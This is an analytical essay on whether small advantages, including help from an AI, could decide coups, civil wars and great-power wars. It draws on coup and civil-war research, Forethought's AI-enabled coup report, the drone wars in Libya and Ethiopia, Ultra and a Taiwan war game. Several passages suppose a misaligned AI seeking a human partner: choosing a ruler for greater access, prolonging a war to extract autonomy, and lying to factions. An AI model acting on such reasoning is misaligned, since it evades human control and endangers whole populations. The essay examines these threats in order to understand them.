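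Each of the three accounts explains part of what happened. The mutineers had a real grievance. According to allAfrica, they were young men from the front line of the war against jihadist groups, where regular units suffer heavy losses while the presidential guard gets the best equipment and the safest postings. They were badly placed to coordinate, because an anonymous recording gives an undecided officer no commander to follow. They also faced superior force. Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary organisation with its headquarters inside the base, flew drones and fought alongside the guard. The Russian ambassador confirmed that Niger had asked for help.

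allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026) calls the Russian role decisive. It was certainly useful. But the presidential guard had reportedly already driven the attackers back from the palace, so the government might have survived without the Russians and simply taken longer to recover the base. Whether their help was decisive in the stricter sense depends on what other garrisons would have done if the mutineers had still held the base the next morning, and nobody knows that.

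Outside help has also worked for plotters. Powell and Thyne consider it unlikely that the 1953 coup in Iran would have occurred without the CIA's influence, though Iranians carried it out. In Niger the help went to the ruler, who had more to offer in return. An AI looking for a partner might also choose the ruler, since a president can give it access to far more than a disaffected captain can.

### Replacing the people a coup needs

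All of these coups depended on people whom the leaders had to persuade, frighten or mislead. The help considered so far, whether better information or a better appeal, would work by influencing those people. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the much larger claim that advanced AI could make most such people unnecessary.

They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to carry weapons, civil servants to administer, and workers to keep the economy going, so each group can frustrate a seizure of power by refusing. If machines did the soldiers' work and obeyed one person, that person would not need to persuade any soldiers. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

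Forethought describes three ways this could happen. An AI workforce might be openly loyal to the head of an institution, for instance because a president insists that military systems obey the commander-in-chief and nobody specifies clearly what they should do when his orders are illegal. AI systems might instead be secretly loyal to somebody outside the chain of command, most likely an executive of the company that built them. Automating AI research would make this loyalty easier to hide, because fewer human developers could notice it. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and gain an advantage in strategy, persuasion and weapons development that nobody else could match.

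In the example of the ten commanders, a small advantage makes one of them a little less cautious, while full automation removes all ten. Full automation would matter most in countries where coups are now hopeless. Only 12 of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne count took place in Europe, and Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A would-be dictator there has almost no chance of success, and a 10% improvement would leave that chance almost as low. Forethought thinks full automation would make even established democracies vulnerable, because a plotter would no longer need those soldiers. The historical record of how many coups succeeded and how many were close can't confirm or refute this, because nobody has yet been able to attempt a coup of this kind.

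Forethought's argument also assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought said in 2025 that this was far beyond the AI of the time. The first two routes also require governments and armies to have put such systems in important positions. The weaker AI of the opening scenario would still have to deal with colonels, but a misaligned AI with those abilities and that access might not need a human partner for long.

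### Objections and the 2026 debate

Forethought thinks armies will be careful about handing their weapons to systems that one person could command, but expects competition between states to push them towards automation, and expects less scrutiny in a war or other emergency. It adds that an army need not automate completely for a coup to succeed, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

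That precedent may not apply to machines. If Singh is right, a few battalions have been enough largely because other officers expected them to win and did not want to kill fellow soldiers. Officers might be more willing to shoot at robots controlled by one man. They might also see him as a threat to them all, since he would no longer need an officer corps. But if the robots looked unbeatable, officers would still have a reason to stand aside. Whether a small force of robots would be enough probably depends on how much of the army is still human and how strong the robots appear to be.

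Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" also argues that countermeasures could reduce the risk to a very low level. It proposes that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies. These measures are meant to ensure that a plotter again needs the cooperation of many people.

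A more modest version of the worry attracted attention in 2026, after the American developer Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some writers on AI governance argued that such a model makes certain kinds of coup more plausible even without replacing any soldiers, because a smaller group could disrupt a country's essential computer systems at a critical moment. On this view, the number of people needed for a coup falls gradually as AI improves.

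A smaller coalition would let more plots survive long enough to become attempts, because every additional member might betray the plan. But an attempt can disrupt a government without replacing it. The mutineers in Niamey fought in the middle of the capital while state television was off the air, and the army still did not join them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that neither side can now silence the other in a modern country, and that both will have to compete for belief much as election campaigns do. AI could help them compete, but it could also make officers distrust any message that does not come from someone they know, which would favour senior plotters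 and the sitting government.

The spread of AI capabilities could also either lower or raise the risk. Forethought's worst cases depend on a few people having AI that nobody else has, so they become less likely if rivals soon catch up. But if models as capable as Mythos become freely available, many more groups could attempt what once took a large conspiracy. Anthropic responded by giving early access to selected companies that run important infrastructure, so they could repair weaknesses first. This reduces the attackers' advantage while the lead lasts, but it lets a private company choose whom to protect.

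If both sides have similar AI systems, the government usually starts with a net advantage because it already has the officers' personnel files, the intelligence service and the legal right to watch for plots. A plotter with equally good AI would gain most if he already held a senior post, where he could use some of the same resources. Since 1950, coup attempts by people in such posts have succeeded about three times in four without AI.

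## Are civil wars evenly matched, and does outside help settle them?

A coup that splits the army can start a civil war, an armed conflict between a government and one or more groups inside its own country. Both sides may be fighting for survival, and many governments and rebel groups already take outside help, so they might be willing to work with an AI looking for a human partner. The two sides are rarely equal, and rebels are usually far weaker than the government. Even so, the government often fails to defeat them, and the fighting can last for decades.

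### How often rebels match the government

In *It Takes Two*, Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan studied 404 pairings of a government with a rebel group, in 273 conflicts since 1945. A government that fights three groups counts as three pairings. They rated each group's ability to fight a conventional war relative to the government's. The rebels were weaker in about 89% of the observations, equal in 7.4% and stronger in 3.3%.

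These are probably shares of entries in the data, not shares of wars. Each fight gets a new entry for every year or change in the rebels' position, so long fights count many more times than short ones. Weak rebels fight the longest, so they are probably overrepresented. In any given period, a fight was about 1.4 times as likely to end if the rebels were equal to the government as if they were weaker, and about three times as likely if they were stronger. If fights with equal or stronger rebels are shorter in the same proportion, the rebels were weaker in about 81% of fights, equal in 10% and stronger in 9%. This rough correction suggests that rebels can at least match the army in about one fight in five.

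Rebels were especially short of weapons. They could raise large numbers of fighters relative to the government in 8.4% of the observations, win major battles in 2.1%, and obtain arms easily in 1.5%. But they had at least moderate control over territory in 35%.

288 of these conflicts ended, not counting coups and colonial wars. The government won 22% of them and the rebels won 16%. Another 24% ended in a formal agreement, and in the remaining 39% the fighting mostly faded to fewer than 25 deaths a year. So more than six in ten ended without a military winner.

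The next table shows how the rebels' strength affected these endings, according to a statistical model that accounts for the length of the war, the country's income and several other factors. Each number compares the odds that a war ended a given way, rather than continued, with the same odds when the rebels were weaker.

| How the fight ends | Rebels equal to the government | Rebels stronger |
|---|---|---|
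| Rebels win | 3.6 times the odds | 10.8 times |
| Formal agreement | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Government wins | 1.0 times | 1.3 times |
| Fighting fades out | 0.35 times | 1.3 times |

Only the two figures for rebel victories are clearly different from 1. The others come from few cases and could be quite far off.

An "equal" rating does not mean that each side had an even chance. In this model, rebels rated equal to the government are always more likely to win than the government is. Perhaps by the time rebels have grown that strong, the government's army is usually falling apart. Hindsight may also have skewed the ratings, as with historians' ratings of generals.

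A government is most likely to defeat typical rebels at the very start of a civil war. After about 50 days, the fighting is more likely to fade out than to end in a government victory. After about three years, a government victory, a rebel victory and an agreement are all roughly equally likely, but the war will most likely continue through the next year.

### Guerrilla wars and conventional wars

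A war's outcome also depends on how the two sides fight. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, sorted 147 civil wars between 1944 and 2004, each with at least 1,000 deaths, into three kinds. In a conventional war, both sides have heavy weapons and fight along clear front lines. In an irregular, or guerrilla, war, lightly armed rebels avoid open battle with a regular army. In the third kind, which includes Liberia's civil war, neither side has much more than light weapons, and rival militias do most of the fighting.

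Guerrilla wars were the most common, with 78 cases, followed by 49 conventional wars and 20 militia wars. Governments won 66% of the guerrilla wars, rebels won 11%, and 22% ended in a draw. A draw means a settlement in which neither side got everything it wanted. In conventional wars, governments won 38% and rebels about 40%. Half of the militia wars ended in a draw.

On these figures, conventional civil wars are the closest to an even contest on average, though an even split could hide many lopsided wars, as with coups. The figures also cast doubt on the popular idea that guerrilla warfare is the best weapon of the weak. Balcells and Kalyvas think people remember a few famous rebel victories, such as those in China, Cuba and Vietnam, and mistake long guerrilla wars for successful ones. Guerrilla wars lasted 113 months on average, compared with 40 for conventional wars and 49 for militia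 wars.

By Balcells and Kalyvas's count, nearly half of all civil wars had sides with the same class of weapons, but *It Takes Two* rated rebels as equal to the government in only 7.4% of its observations. The two counts measure different things, since armies that both have tanks may still be very unequal. Balcells and Kalyvas also count whole wars, so a short conventional war counts as much as a long one, and they leave out small insurgencies, which are usually the most lopsided.

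Balcells and Kalyvas repeated the analysis with a second list of conflicts, which goes up to 2008 and includes smaller ones. Guerrilla wars again lasted longer, and governments again won conventional wars less often, but the rebels' advantage in conventional wars was no longer statistically clear. The findings about how long wars last are therefore more secure than those about who wins them.

During the Cold War, two-thirds of major civil wars were guerrilla wars. After 1991, only about a quarter were, and nearly half were conventional. Balcells and Kalyvas attribute much of this change to the end of superpower aid, which had armed both governments and rebels. Governments had stayed stronger, but rebels who could not otherwise have fought could keep up a guerrilla campaign. When the aid stopped, many of those wars could no longer continue. If the later pattern has held, there may be more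 wars today in which a small advantage could matter.

### Does foreign help change who wins?

Nobody has measured how AI help affects a civil war, but researchers have studied the nearest equivalent, foreign help. Karlén, in *Historical trends in external support in civil wars*, says that most armed conflicts receive foreign help. It can mean soldiers, weapons or money, so studies often combine very different kinds of help.

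Balcells and Kalyvas rated the military, financial and ideological support each side received, and compared wars with medium or high support to wars with little or none. After controlling for other differences, wars lasted about 2.2 times as long if the rebels had substantial support. They lasted about 1.7 times as long if the government did, though the evidence for this was weaker. In the main analysis, support for either side had no statistically clear effect on who won.

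The analysis behind that result covered only 131 wars. Its best estimate was that foreign support multiplied the rebels' odds of winning by about 2.3, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to nearly 8. A second version of the analysis did find a clear benefit for rebels. Foreign support may therefore help rebels a lot, but the sample is too small to tell.

Sullivan and Karreth (2015), in *The conditional impact of military intervention on internal armed conflict outcomes*, studied only direct military intervention in conflicts between 1945 and 2010. They expected foreign forces to help a side win only if it mainly lacked conventional fighting power. Rebels usually have that problem, and intervention on their side had large effects on the outcome. Governments usually do not, and intervention on their side improved their chances only when the rebels' fighting capacity matched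 or exceeded their own.

This partly agrees with Tullock's formula, in which a fixed addition, such as foreign troops, can help a small army more than a large one. But the formula doesn't account for what kind of strength a side lacks. A government that already wins every open battle gains little from more tanks if it can't find the rebels. The ratings in *It Takes Two* imply that rebels are as strong as the government in only about one year of fighting in nine. If so, foreign troops can seldom rescue a government.

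AI might help governments in guerrilla wars more than the record of foreign troops suggests. *It Takes Two* notes that defeating a small insurgency takes careful policing more than decisive battles, because the rebels hide among other people and have few bases to attack. Balcells and Kalyvas add that guerrillas are so weak that they rely on civilians not to report them. A system that could pick out rebels from phone records and drone footage would give governments information they lack and make civilians' silence less useful to the rebels. It might also mistake civilians for rebels and drive their relatives to join the rebellion, as indiscriminate repression often does.

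### Helpers choose their wars

Foreign powers choose where to intervene, which makes their effect hard to measure. Suppose they help rebels who already have a 40% chance of winning and ignore those with a 10% chance, and that their help has no effect. The rebels they help will still win four times as often as the others. Sudduth found in *Where Do Third Parties Intervene?* that stronger rebels were more likely to attract military intervention on their side, but only from democracies.

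For governments, the bias may be in the opposite direction. A ruler who is almost sure to win doesn't need foreign soldiers, so those soldiers may go mostly to governments in trouble, much as the AI-made advertisements in the midterms went to races that parties feared losing. These choices could explain some of the difference Sullivan and Karreth found between help for rebels and help for governments, but they less easily explain why help for governments worked against strong rebels in particular.

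The most effective outside help may also prevent wars, and a list of civil wars leaves out those cases. *Preventing Civil War* argues that a foreign power can be so strong that people who expect it to defend their government don't rebel, because they would have almost no chance of winning. Their government, feeling safe, then has less reason to treat them well. If a ruler's AI deterred rebellion in the same way, it might remove a threat that had restrained him, even though it won no wars.

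Both sides in a civil war often have outside help. Han and Keskin (2025), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention*, note that earlier research found such wars tend to last longer. They argue that a war's length also depends on how the foreign states on the two sides are connected to each other, and that treating each camp as a single actor is a mistake. Connections between helpers might also matter if rival factions used AI systems from rival companies, or copies of the same system.

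### Drones in Libya and Ethiopia

Many observers credit imported drones with saving a government in two recent wars. In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, a commander who controlled most of eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the capital and seat of the UN-recognised government. The United Arab Emirates supported him with armed drones, and Russian mercenaries later joined his front line. Turkey backed the government, and its Bayraktar TB2 drones struck Haftar's supply lines and air defences. By June 2020 Haftar's forces had lost their main air base in the west and retreated from the capital.

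Turkish help as a whole quite possibly decided the battle for Tripoli, but it is much harder to show that the drones did. The government had flown TB2 drones since mid-2019, and Haftar's forces were still in the southern suburbs at the end of the year. The breakthrough came after Turkey greatly increased its help in early 2020, sending officers, air defences, jamming equipment and thousands of Syrian fighters. The air defences may have mattered as much as the drones, because they stopped Haftar's side from attacking freely from the air. Haftar's Russian mercenaries also withdrew from the Tripoli front in May, just before his forces retreated.

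The help also did not settle the wider war. As the government's forces moved east, Egypt threatened to intervene, and fighter jets arrived from Russia to support Haftar. The front stopped near the city of Sirte, the sides signed a ceasefire in October 2020, and Libya remained divided. Turkey had already got something in return in November 2019, when the government, badly in need of protection, signed a sea-boundary deal that Turkey wanted and an agreement on military cooperation.

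In November 2020, war began between Ethiopia's federal government and the leaders of the northern region of Tigray. Tigrayan forces retook their regional capital in June 2021, and by late November they had advanced to within roughly 200 kilometres of Addis Ababa. The government had declared a state of emergency, and several foreign governments were telling their citizens to leave. A few weeks later the Tigrayans were retreating, and by the end of December they were back in Tigray. During the autumn, the government had acquired armed drones from abroad, including Turkish ones.

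The timing and terrain both fit the claim that drones turned the war. The Tigrayans depended on a few long roads, where trucks and fuel were easy to see from the air. As they withdrew, their leaders asked the United Nations for a no-fly zone, which suggests that air attacks were hurting them, though a defeated army may prefer to blame foreign drones. The Tigrayans had also stretched their supply lines over hundreds of kilometres of hostile country, and they faced huge numbers of new government soldiers as well as militias from the Amhara and Afar regions. Afar resistance had kept them from cutting the road to the port of Djibouti. Drones are most useful against an overextended army, so the drones and the long supply lines may have been decisive only in combination.

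Even in Ethiopia the drones didn't end the war. Fighting resumed in August 2022, and the two sides made peace that November after a large ground offensive in which Eritrean troops fought on the government's side.

Both cases match what Sullivan and Karreth found. The governments faced opponents who could fight their armies in the open, and foreign help made a difference. Neither case is much evidence about fighting guerrillas who move on foot and hide in villages. The help was also large. Turkey's effort in Libya was a substantial military intervention, so that case is poor evidence that a slight advantage would have been enough.

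### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's essay on the conquistadors describes outsiders who gained far more than a sea boundary. One of its three cases is Cortés's conquest of Mexico. Another is Francisco Pizarro, who arrived in the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He reached the emperor just after the emperor had defeated his brother. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor, took him hostage and gave orders through him for months. He then killed the emperor, allied with some Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco.

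The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out in 1506 to seize for Portugal the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He was usually outnumbered, with about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons. By 1513 he had largely succeeded. Kokotajlo thinks Portuguese technology was only somewhat better and, as with Cortés, gives much of the credit to diplomacy, since Afonso often used local conflicts to find allies.

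The readers who thought Kokotajlo had neglected disease cited historians who argue that smallpox and other European diseases had wrecked American societies before or during the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, so such conquests don't require it. He also argued that disease helped the Spanish indirectly, by causing chaos and weakening their opponents. He thought that even if it had cut the Aztecs' and Incas' power by 90%, the conquerors would still have beaten forces many times larger than their own. Another reader disagreed, because a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, and with it far more than 90% of its power.

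Afonso's success counts against the claim that small forces need an epidemic to win, but his aims were much more modest than those of the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru. He wanted ports rather than an empire, and ships let him choose where to fight. His success shows that outsiders can take valuable positions inside a region without deciding who rules it. Disease can't have been the whole explanation for the conquests of Mexico and Peru either. Smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies, and when the Inca ruler Manco besieged Cuzco in 1536, the Spaniards probably survived only because thousands of Andean allies fought for them, some led by Manco's own brothers.

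Kokotajlo also says he did not pick convenient examples, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But he found Afonso by looking for a third success, so his cases don't show how often such attempts fail. In Yucatán, for example, Spaniards tried the same method among many small Maya dynasties, but the alliances proved unreliable and the Spaniards never controlled the whole peninsula.

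### Did the outsiders make the contests close?

Neither the Spanish conquest of Peru nor that of Mexico began as a close contest. The Inca civil war had just ended in a clear victory when Pizarro arrived. By capturing and killing the winner, he gave the losing side another chance. In Mexico, the Tlaxcalans were considering a revolt against the Aztecs, but they had little chance of taking the capital on their own. By the final assault in 1521, the two sides were similar in number, because Cortés had helped bring together a coalition that had not existed two years earlier.

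The Spaniards were only about 1% of that army. If the sides had been equal and only numbers mattered, 1% more soldiers would have raised the coalition's chance of winning from 50% to 50.5% in Tullock's formula with m at 2. Their weapons and horses made each Spaniard worth more than one ordinary soldier, but their largest contribution was probably persuading cities that distrusted one another to fight together. Each city was already hostile to the Aztecs but, like the officers in a coup, needed to believe that others would join.

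An outsider may therefore not need a contest that is already close. It can look for a strong ruler whose many enemies have never united, and offer to connect them. An AI could do some of this without soldiers, by carrying messages, proposing terms and telling each group, truthfully or falsely, what the others have promised. But it could not be there in person, as Cortés was, with men who fought and died beside his allies, and rebel leaders might trust that more than a voice on a phone.

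The local rulers were also using the Spaniards. The Spaniards were bitterly divided, and Cortés had to defeat an army that his own superiors had sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo asks why no local leader played the conquerors off against one another and came out on top. He answers partly that the Spaniards had more experience of this kind of politics. They may also have benefited from being the link between allies who had little reason to trust each other. Once the Aztecs had fallen, those allies would have found it hard to unite against the Spaniards.

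### Wars that nobody wins

The conquests turned against the old rulers within a few years, but many civil wars last much longer with hardly any movement. A small change would rarely reverse the result of such a war, even though people often call these wars evenly balanced.

*It Takes Two* explains this by separating two kinds of rebel strength: the power to threaten the government at its centre and the power to survive in the rebels' home area. The Colombian guerrilla group FARC never captured a significant city, but the army couldn't drive it out of its remote strongholds. Wars in which rebels held territory were about 38% less likely to end in any given period.

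Suppose an army has a strength of 100 near the capital but only 20 in distant mountains, where roads are bad and the people are hostile. The rebels have a strength of 30 in the mountains and 10 near the capital. Whoever is stronger in a place wins there, so the army holds the capital and the rebels hold the mountains. If AI makes the army 10% stronger, its strength in the mountains rises to 22 and it still loses there. To win the war, the army would need to become more than 50% stronger, or the rebels more than ten times as strong. Smaller gains would change how many people die but not who controls either area.

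A settlement requires each side to trust the other to keep to the terms. *Civil War Termination* (2013) points out that rebel groups rarely offer to disband in exchange for a particular policy change. They demand control of the state or of a region, because the government could go back on its promises after they disarm. The government has little reason to make concessions to rebels who cannot threaten the capital. Wars ended sooner when the rebels had a legal political party or similar organisation, which gave them another way to press their demands.

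A stalemate limits what help can achieve, but a side may need that help for longer. In the example, suppose that 12 of the rebels' 30 units of strength in the mountains depend on an AI that finds the army's patrols. Without the AI, they would have 18 and lose to the army, which has 20. The help is decisive, even though it will never bring the rebels to power. Because they need it every month, the AI can ask for something more each time. If the AI wants access or autonomy, a long war may suit it better than a quick victory, after which the rebels might no longer need it.

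The rebels would have the same problem as movements that relied on a superpower during the Cold War, many of which could not continue once the aid ended. But a long war gives them time to train their own people, find another supplier or notice that their helper is not trying to make them win quickly.

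## Could a small advantage decide a war between great powers?

Great powers are the few states with armed forces strong enough to fight any other state. They have fought one another in only about eight wars since 1815: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866 and against France in 1870, Japan against Russia in 1904, the two world wars, and the Korean War, in which China fought the United States. Historians disagree about whether Japan in 1904 or China in 1950 was a great power, and about whether to count border battles such as those between Soviet and Japanese troops in 1939. No two great powers with nuclear weapons have fought a full-scale war.

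We can learn very little from eight wars about how often such wars are close. If historians agreed that a small change would have reversed two of them, the best guess for the underlying rate would be 25%, but any rate from about 3% to 65% would fit. Historians probably wouldn't agree on the two, and the wars have little in common. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks, while the world wars lasted for years and drew in dozens of countries. Any estimate therefore has to rely on a wider set of conflicts.

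### How well can anyone predict the winner?

Political scientists usually measure a country's strength with an index that averages its shares of the world's population, city dwellers, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The *capability ratio* compares the two sides' scores. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another, and found that it did barely better than random guessing. They then trained machine-learning models on the same underlying data, and the forecasts were about ten times as good.

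A tenfold improvement may still leave forecasts poor. If the capability ratio removed 1% of a guesser's error, forecasts ten times as good would remove only 10%. Most militarised disputes also never become wars, let alone wars between great powers. Still, the result means that the earlier forecasts failed partly because the index measured power badly. The index counts a given share of the world's steel as equal to the same share of its soldiers, in both 1850 and 1990, and there is no good reason to expect that to hold.

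*The Balance of Power and War* describes another measure of national power, which counts only the income left over once everybody has enough to stay alive, because a large, poor country can't buy weapons with the income its people need for food. Battle deaths are hard to predict too. In *Predicting the costs of war*, the best machine-learning method was only 25% better than a simple baseline at forecasting battle deaths in conflicts between 1816 and 2007.

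Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argued in his book *Military Power* (2004) that numbers and technology matter less than *force employment*, the way an army uses what it has. He thinks that successful armies since 1918 have used cover, spread out, moved in small groups while others fired on the enemy, and defended in depth with troops in reserve. One of his cases is the German spring offensive of 1918, which broke through trench lines that had barely moved for years, without any large advantage in numbers or equipment. Another is Operation Goodwood in Normandy in 1944, where the British had far more tanks than the Germans and controlled the air, but lost hundreds of tanks against a deep defence and gained only a few miles.

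If Biddle is right, how much AI improves weapons depends on how well the enemy fights. Better sensors would be very effective against tanks parked in the open and much less useful against an army that hides well. AI might also improve how an army uses its forces, for instance by coordinating artillery with infantry. But Biddle thinks many armies fail at this for political reasons. For example, some rulers don't let junior officers act on their own because they fear a coup, and an AI planner would not remove that fear.

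Biddle's theory explains past battles better than it forecasts new ones. According to the Dupuy Institute, he wrote that none of the rival ways of assessing military power has been proven, including Lanchester's equations and the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. He also called the record of predictions based on force employment "poor".

### A war can be hard to predict without being close

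Even if experts can barely beat a coin toss at predicting who wins great-power wars, those wars may not be close enough for a small advantage to decide them. Suppose the side with the better officers is certain to win each of 100 wars. A forecaster who knows about steel production but not about officers may predict only half of them correctly, yet slightly better weapons wouldn't change any of the results. If all 100 wars were toss-ups, the same forecaster would also get about half right, but slightly better weapons might change several results.

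Carroll and Kenkel got better forecasts from the same data by using better methods, which gives some reason to think that the unpredictability is partly due to the forecaster's limitations. But nobody knows how much unpredictability would remain if a forecaster knew everything that could be known beforehand, and the importance of a small advantage depends on that remainder.

Prediction is harder still because weak sides tend to avoid contests they expect to lose. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that whether a war breaks out is partly a matter of chance, because uncertainty plays a large part in causing wars. The wars that do happen are therefore likely to be those in which the visible measures of strength were misleading or led the two sides to different conclusions. Forecasts based on those measures would then do badly even if most of the wars were lopsided.

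AI may make rival states more likely to disagree about who would win a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that AI systems and people could easily disagree about who would win a war between them because AI capabilities are so hard to measure. The same reasoning applies to two states that both rely on AI. Each knows how its own systems performed in tests but little about the other's, and no earlier war shows how they perform against each other.

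Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was lopsided but hard to predict. The French and their allies had about as many soldiers as the Germans and more tanks. Most observers expected a long war, but France asked for an armistice within six weeks. The main German attack came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where columns of vehicles sat in traffic jams. French airmen saw some of them, but their commanders didn't believe that this was the main attack. Some historians think that heavy bombing of those roads might have stopped the offensive. If so, the campaign was close even though it ended in a rout, and a little help identifying the main attack might have changed the result if French commanders had believed it.

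### Allied codebreaking: useful or decisive?

The best-documented case of such help is Allied codebreaking in the Second World War. At Bletchley Park, the British read many of the messages that Germany and Italy enciphered by machine, and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. This was a substantial advantage, and the enemy had little to match it. The staff grew from about 120 people in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) asked how the war would have gone without Ultra. He had worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

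Hinsley's clearest example is the Atlantic in 1941. German U-boats sank about 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June. Bletchley then began to read the German navy's messages almost as soon as they were sent, and the British steered convoys around the waiting U-boats. From July to December, losses averaged 120,000 tons a month. By one calculation, this saved about 350 ships. Hinsley gives Ultra the whole credit for this, but not for the larger victory of 1943, when the Allies also had better radar, more aircraft and new groups of escort ships.

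In North Africa, Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted German messages, was probably decisive in July 1942, when the armies were closely matched, but only useful in October. After a defeat at Gazala in June, the British were retreating through Egypt, and Hinsley thinks only Ultra stopped the German commander, Erwin Rommel, from taking the country. Claude Auchinleck, who commanded the British forces, thought so too. By the battle of Alamein in October, the British had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as their enemy. They were still reading German messages, but Hinsley thinks this mattered less than their numbers.

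Hinsley argued that without Ultra, the Allies would have lost Egypt and Malta, which would have delayed their control of the Mediterranean by at least a year. U-boats would also have kept them from building up enough supplies in Britain to invade France in 1944, and he thought the invasion might not have happened until 1946. In a second lecture with the same title, Hinsley (1993) said that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. But a memoir of him published by the British Academy records a lower estimate of his, at least one year and perhaps two.

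Hinsley was more certain that the Allies would have won without Ultra. The British survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and the Soviet Union survived the first German attacks without any, as far as he knew. After the United States entered the war in December 1941, he thought, the three countries together were bound to defeat Germany, though without Ultra they would have done so more slowly and after much more destruction. By his account, one of the greatest intelligence advantages in the history of war decided several campaigns and saved a great many lives, but did not change who won.

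Timing helps to explain this. A modest amount of help might have mattered most in 1940 and early 1941, when Britain was in most danger, but Bletchley could then read only a few of the enemy's ciphers. By the time it could read most of them, Britain had two enormous allies.

Historians have since questioned the size of the effect. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, said in the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that Bletchley hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as some had claimed. A reviewer of Max Hastings's *The Secret War* in The New York Review of Books calls claims that Ultra shortened the war by months or years "specious", because nobody can measure the effect of such work, and says it is impossible to tell whether Ultra saved Britain from collapse in the Atlantic.

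The atom bomb also casts doubt on the longest estimates. The war in Europe ended in May 1945, so two to four more years would have extended it to between 1947 and 1949, but the United States had atom bombs by August 1945. When asked about this at the 1993 lecture, Hinsley said that the Allies might well have dropped one on Germany, but he left it out of his estimate as speculation. His higher figures hold only if the Allies would not have used the bomb on Germany, or if Germany would have fought on after they did.

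Any estimate also has to allow for the other side's codebreakers. The German navy had a staff of 6,000 who read British naval codes often enough to follow many convoys, and the Royal Navy did not act on warnings about this until June 1943. German intelligence also read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo during the first half of 1942, which helped Rommel win at Gazala. In the First World War the net advantage may have been small, since Ferris found that German successes cancelled out most British ones, according to a CIA review of his book.

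The British kept their advantage because they hid it. Before they attacked a supply ship that Ultra had located, they sent an aircraft or submarine to be seen near it, so that the Germans and Italians would blame the sighting. Hinsley says that the enemy came to believe Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25. The Germans could have made their ciphers safe if they had been sure the British were reading them. Even adding a fourth wheel to the navy's machines in 1942 stopped Bletchley from reading their messages from February to December. Help that leaves obvious traces on a battlefield would probably draw a response much sooner.

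Ferris reaches a different verdict on a smaller war, the Falklands in 1982. He doubts that Britain could have beaten Argentina without GCHQ, which told British commanders within hours what orders Argentine forces had received. The war lasted ten weeks, and both sides fought far from most of their forces. Argentina had no time to find out how Britain was learning its orders, and no larger allies were coming to decide the war. Intelligence may therefore be more likely to decide short, limited wars than long ones between coalitions.

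### AI targeting in the Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. News organisations reported that Anthropic's model Claude suggested targets within the system and ranked them by importance. American commanders said they had struck more than a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, and that people made the final decisions about what to hit.

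These reports are about speed, and none of them establishes that AI changed the outcome of the war. An AI that does the work of a large planning staff in hours is useful because it lowers the cost of each strike and gives the enemy less time to move things. But the attackers had far stronger air forces and could have struck the same targets more slowly. Showing that AI was decisive would require estimating how many fewer targets the attackers would have hit without it, then showing that Iran's government would have behaved differently as a result. The second step is much harder, because a government can lose many buildings and launchers without giving in.

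The war is also a poor guide to a fight between equals, because each great power would have its own targeting software and satellites and could jam or deceive the other's.

### War games of an invasion of Taiwan

The war between great powers that planners study most is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States intervenes. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a war game of such an invasion, set in 2026, which they designed for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, and ran 24 times with different assumptions. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion and Taiwan kept its own government. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) notes that the scenarios ranged from a quick Chinese defeat through a long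 stalemate to a Chinese victory.

Even when they won, the defenders lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, according to CSIS, and the fighting wrecked Taiwan's economy. The American navy typically lost two aircraft carriers. As Task & Purpose highlighted, American casualties in three weeks came to about half those of twenty years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. China lost most of its invasion fleet, and tens of thousands of its soldiers were captured.

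Four assumptions affected the result most. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* explains two of them. Taiwan's own troops had to fight hard to give American forces time to destroy the Chinese landing ships and the ports and airfields that the invaders had captured. American forces also had to take part directly, because sending weapons, as Western countries have done for Ukraine, would not work once Chinese ships and missiles had cut off the island. The other two were that Japan let American forces fight from bases on its territory, and that the United States had plenty of long-range missiles that could sink ships from outside the reach of Chinese defences.

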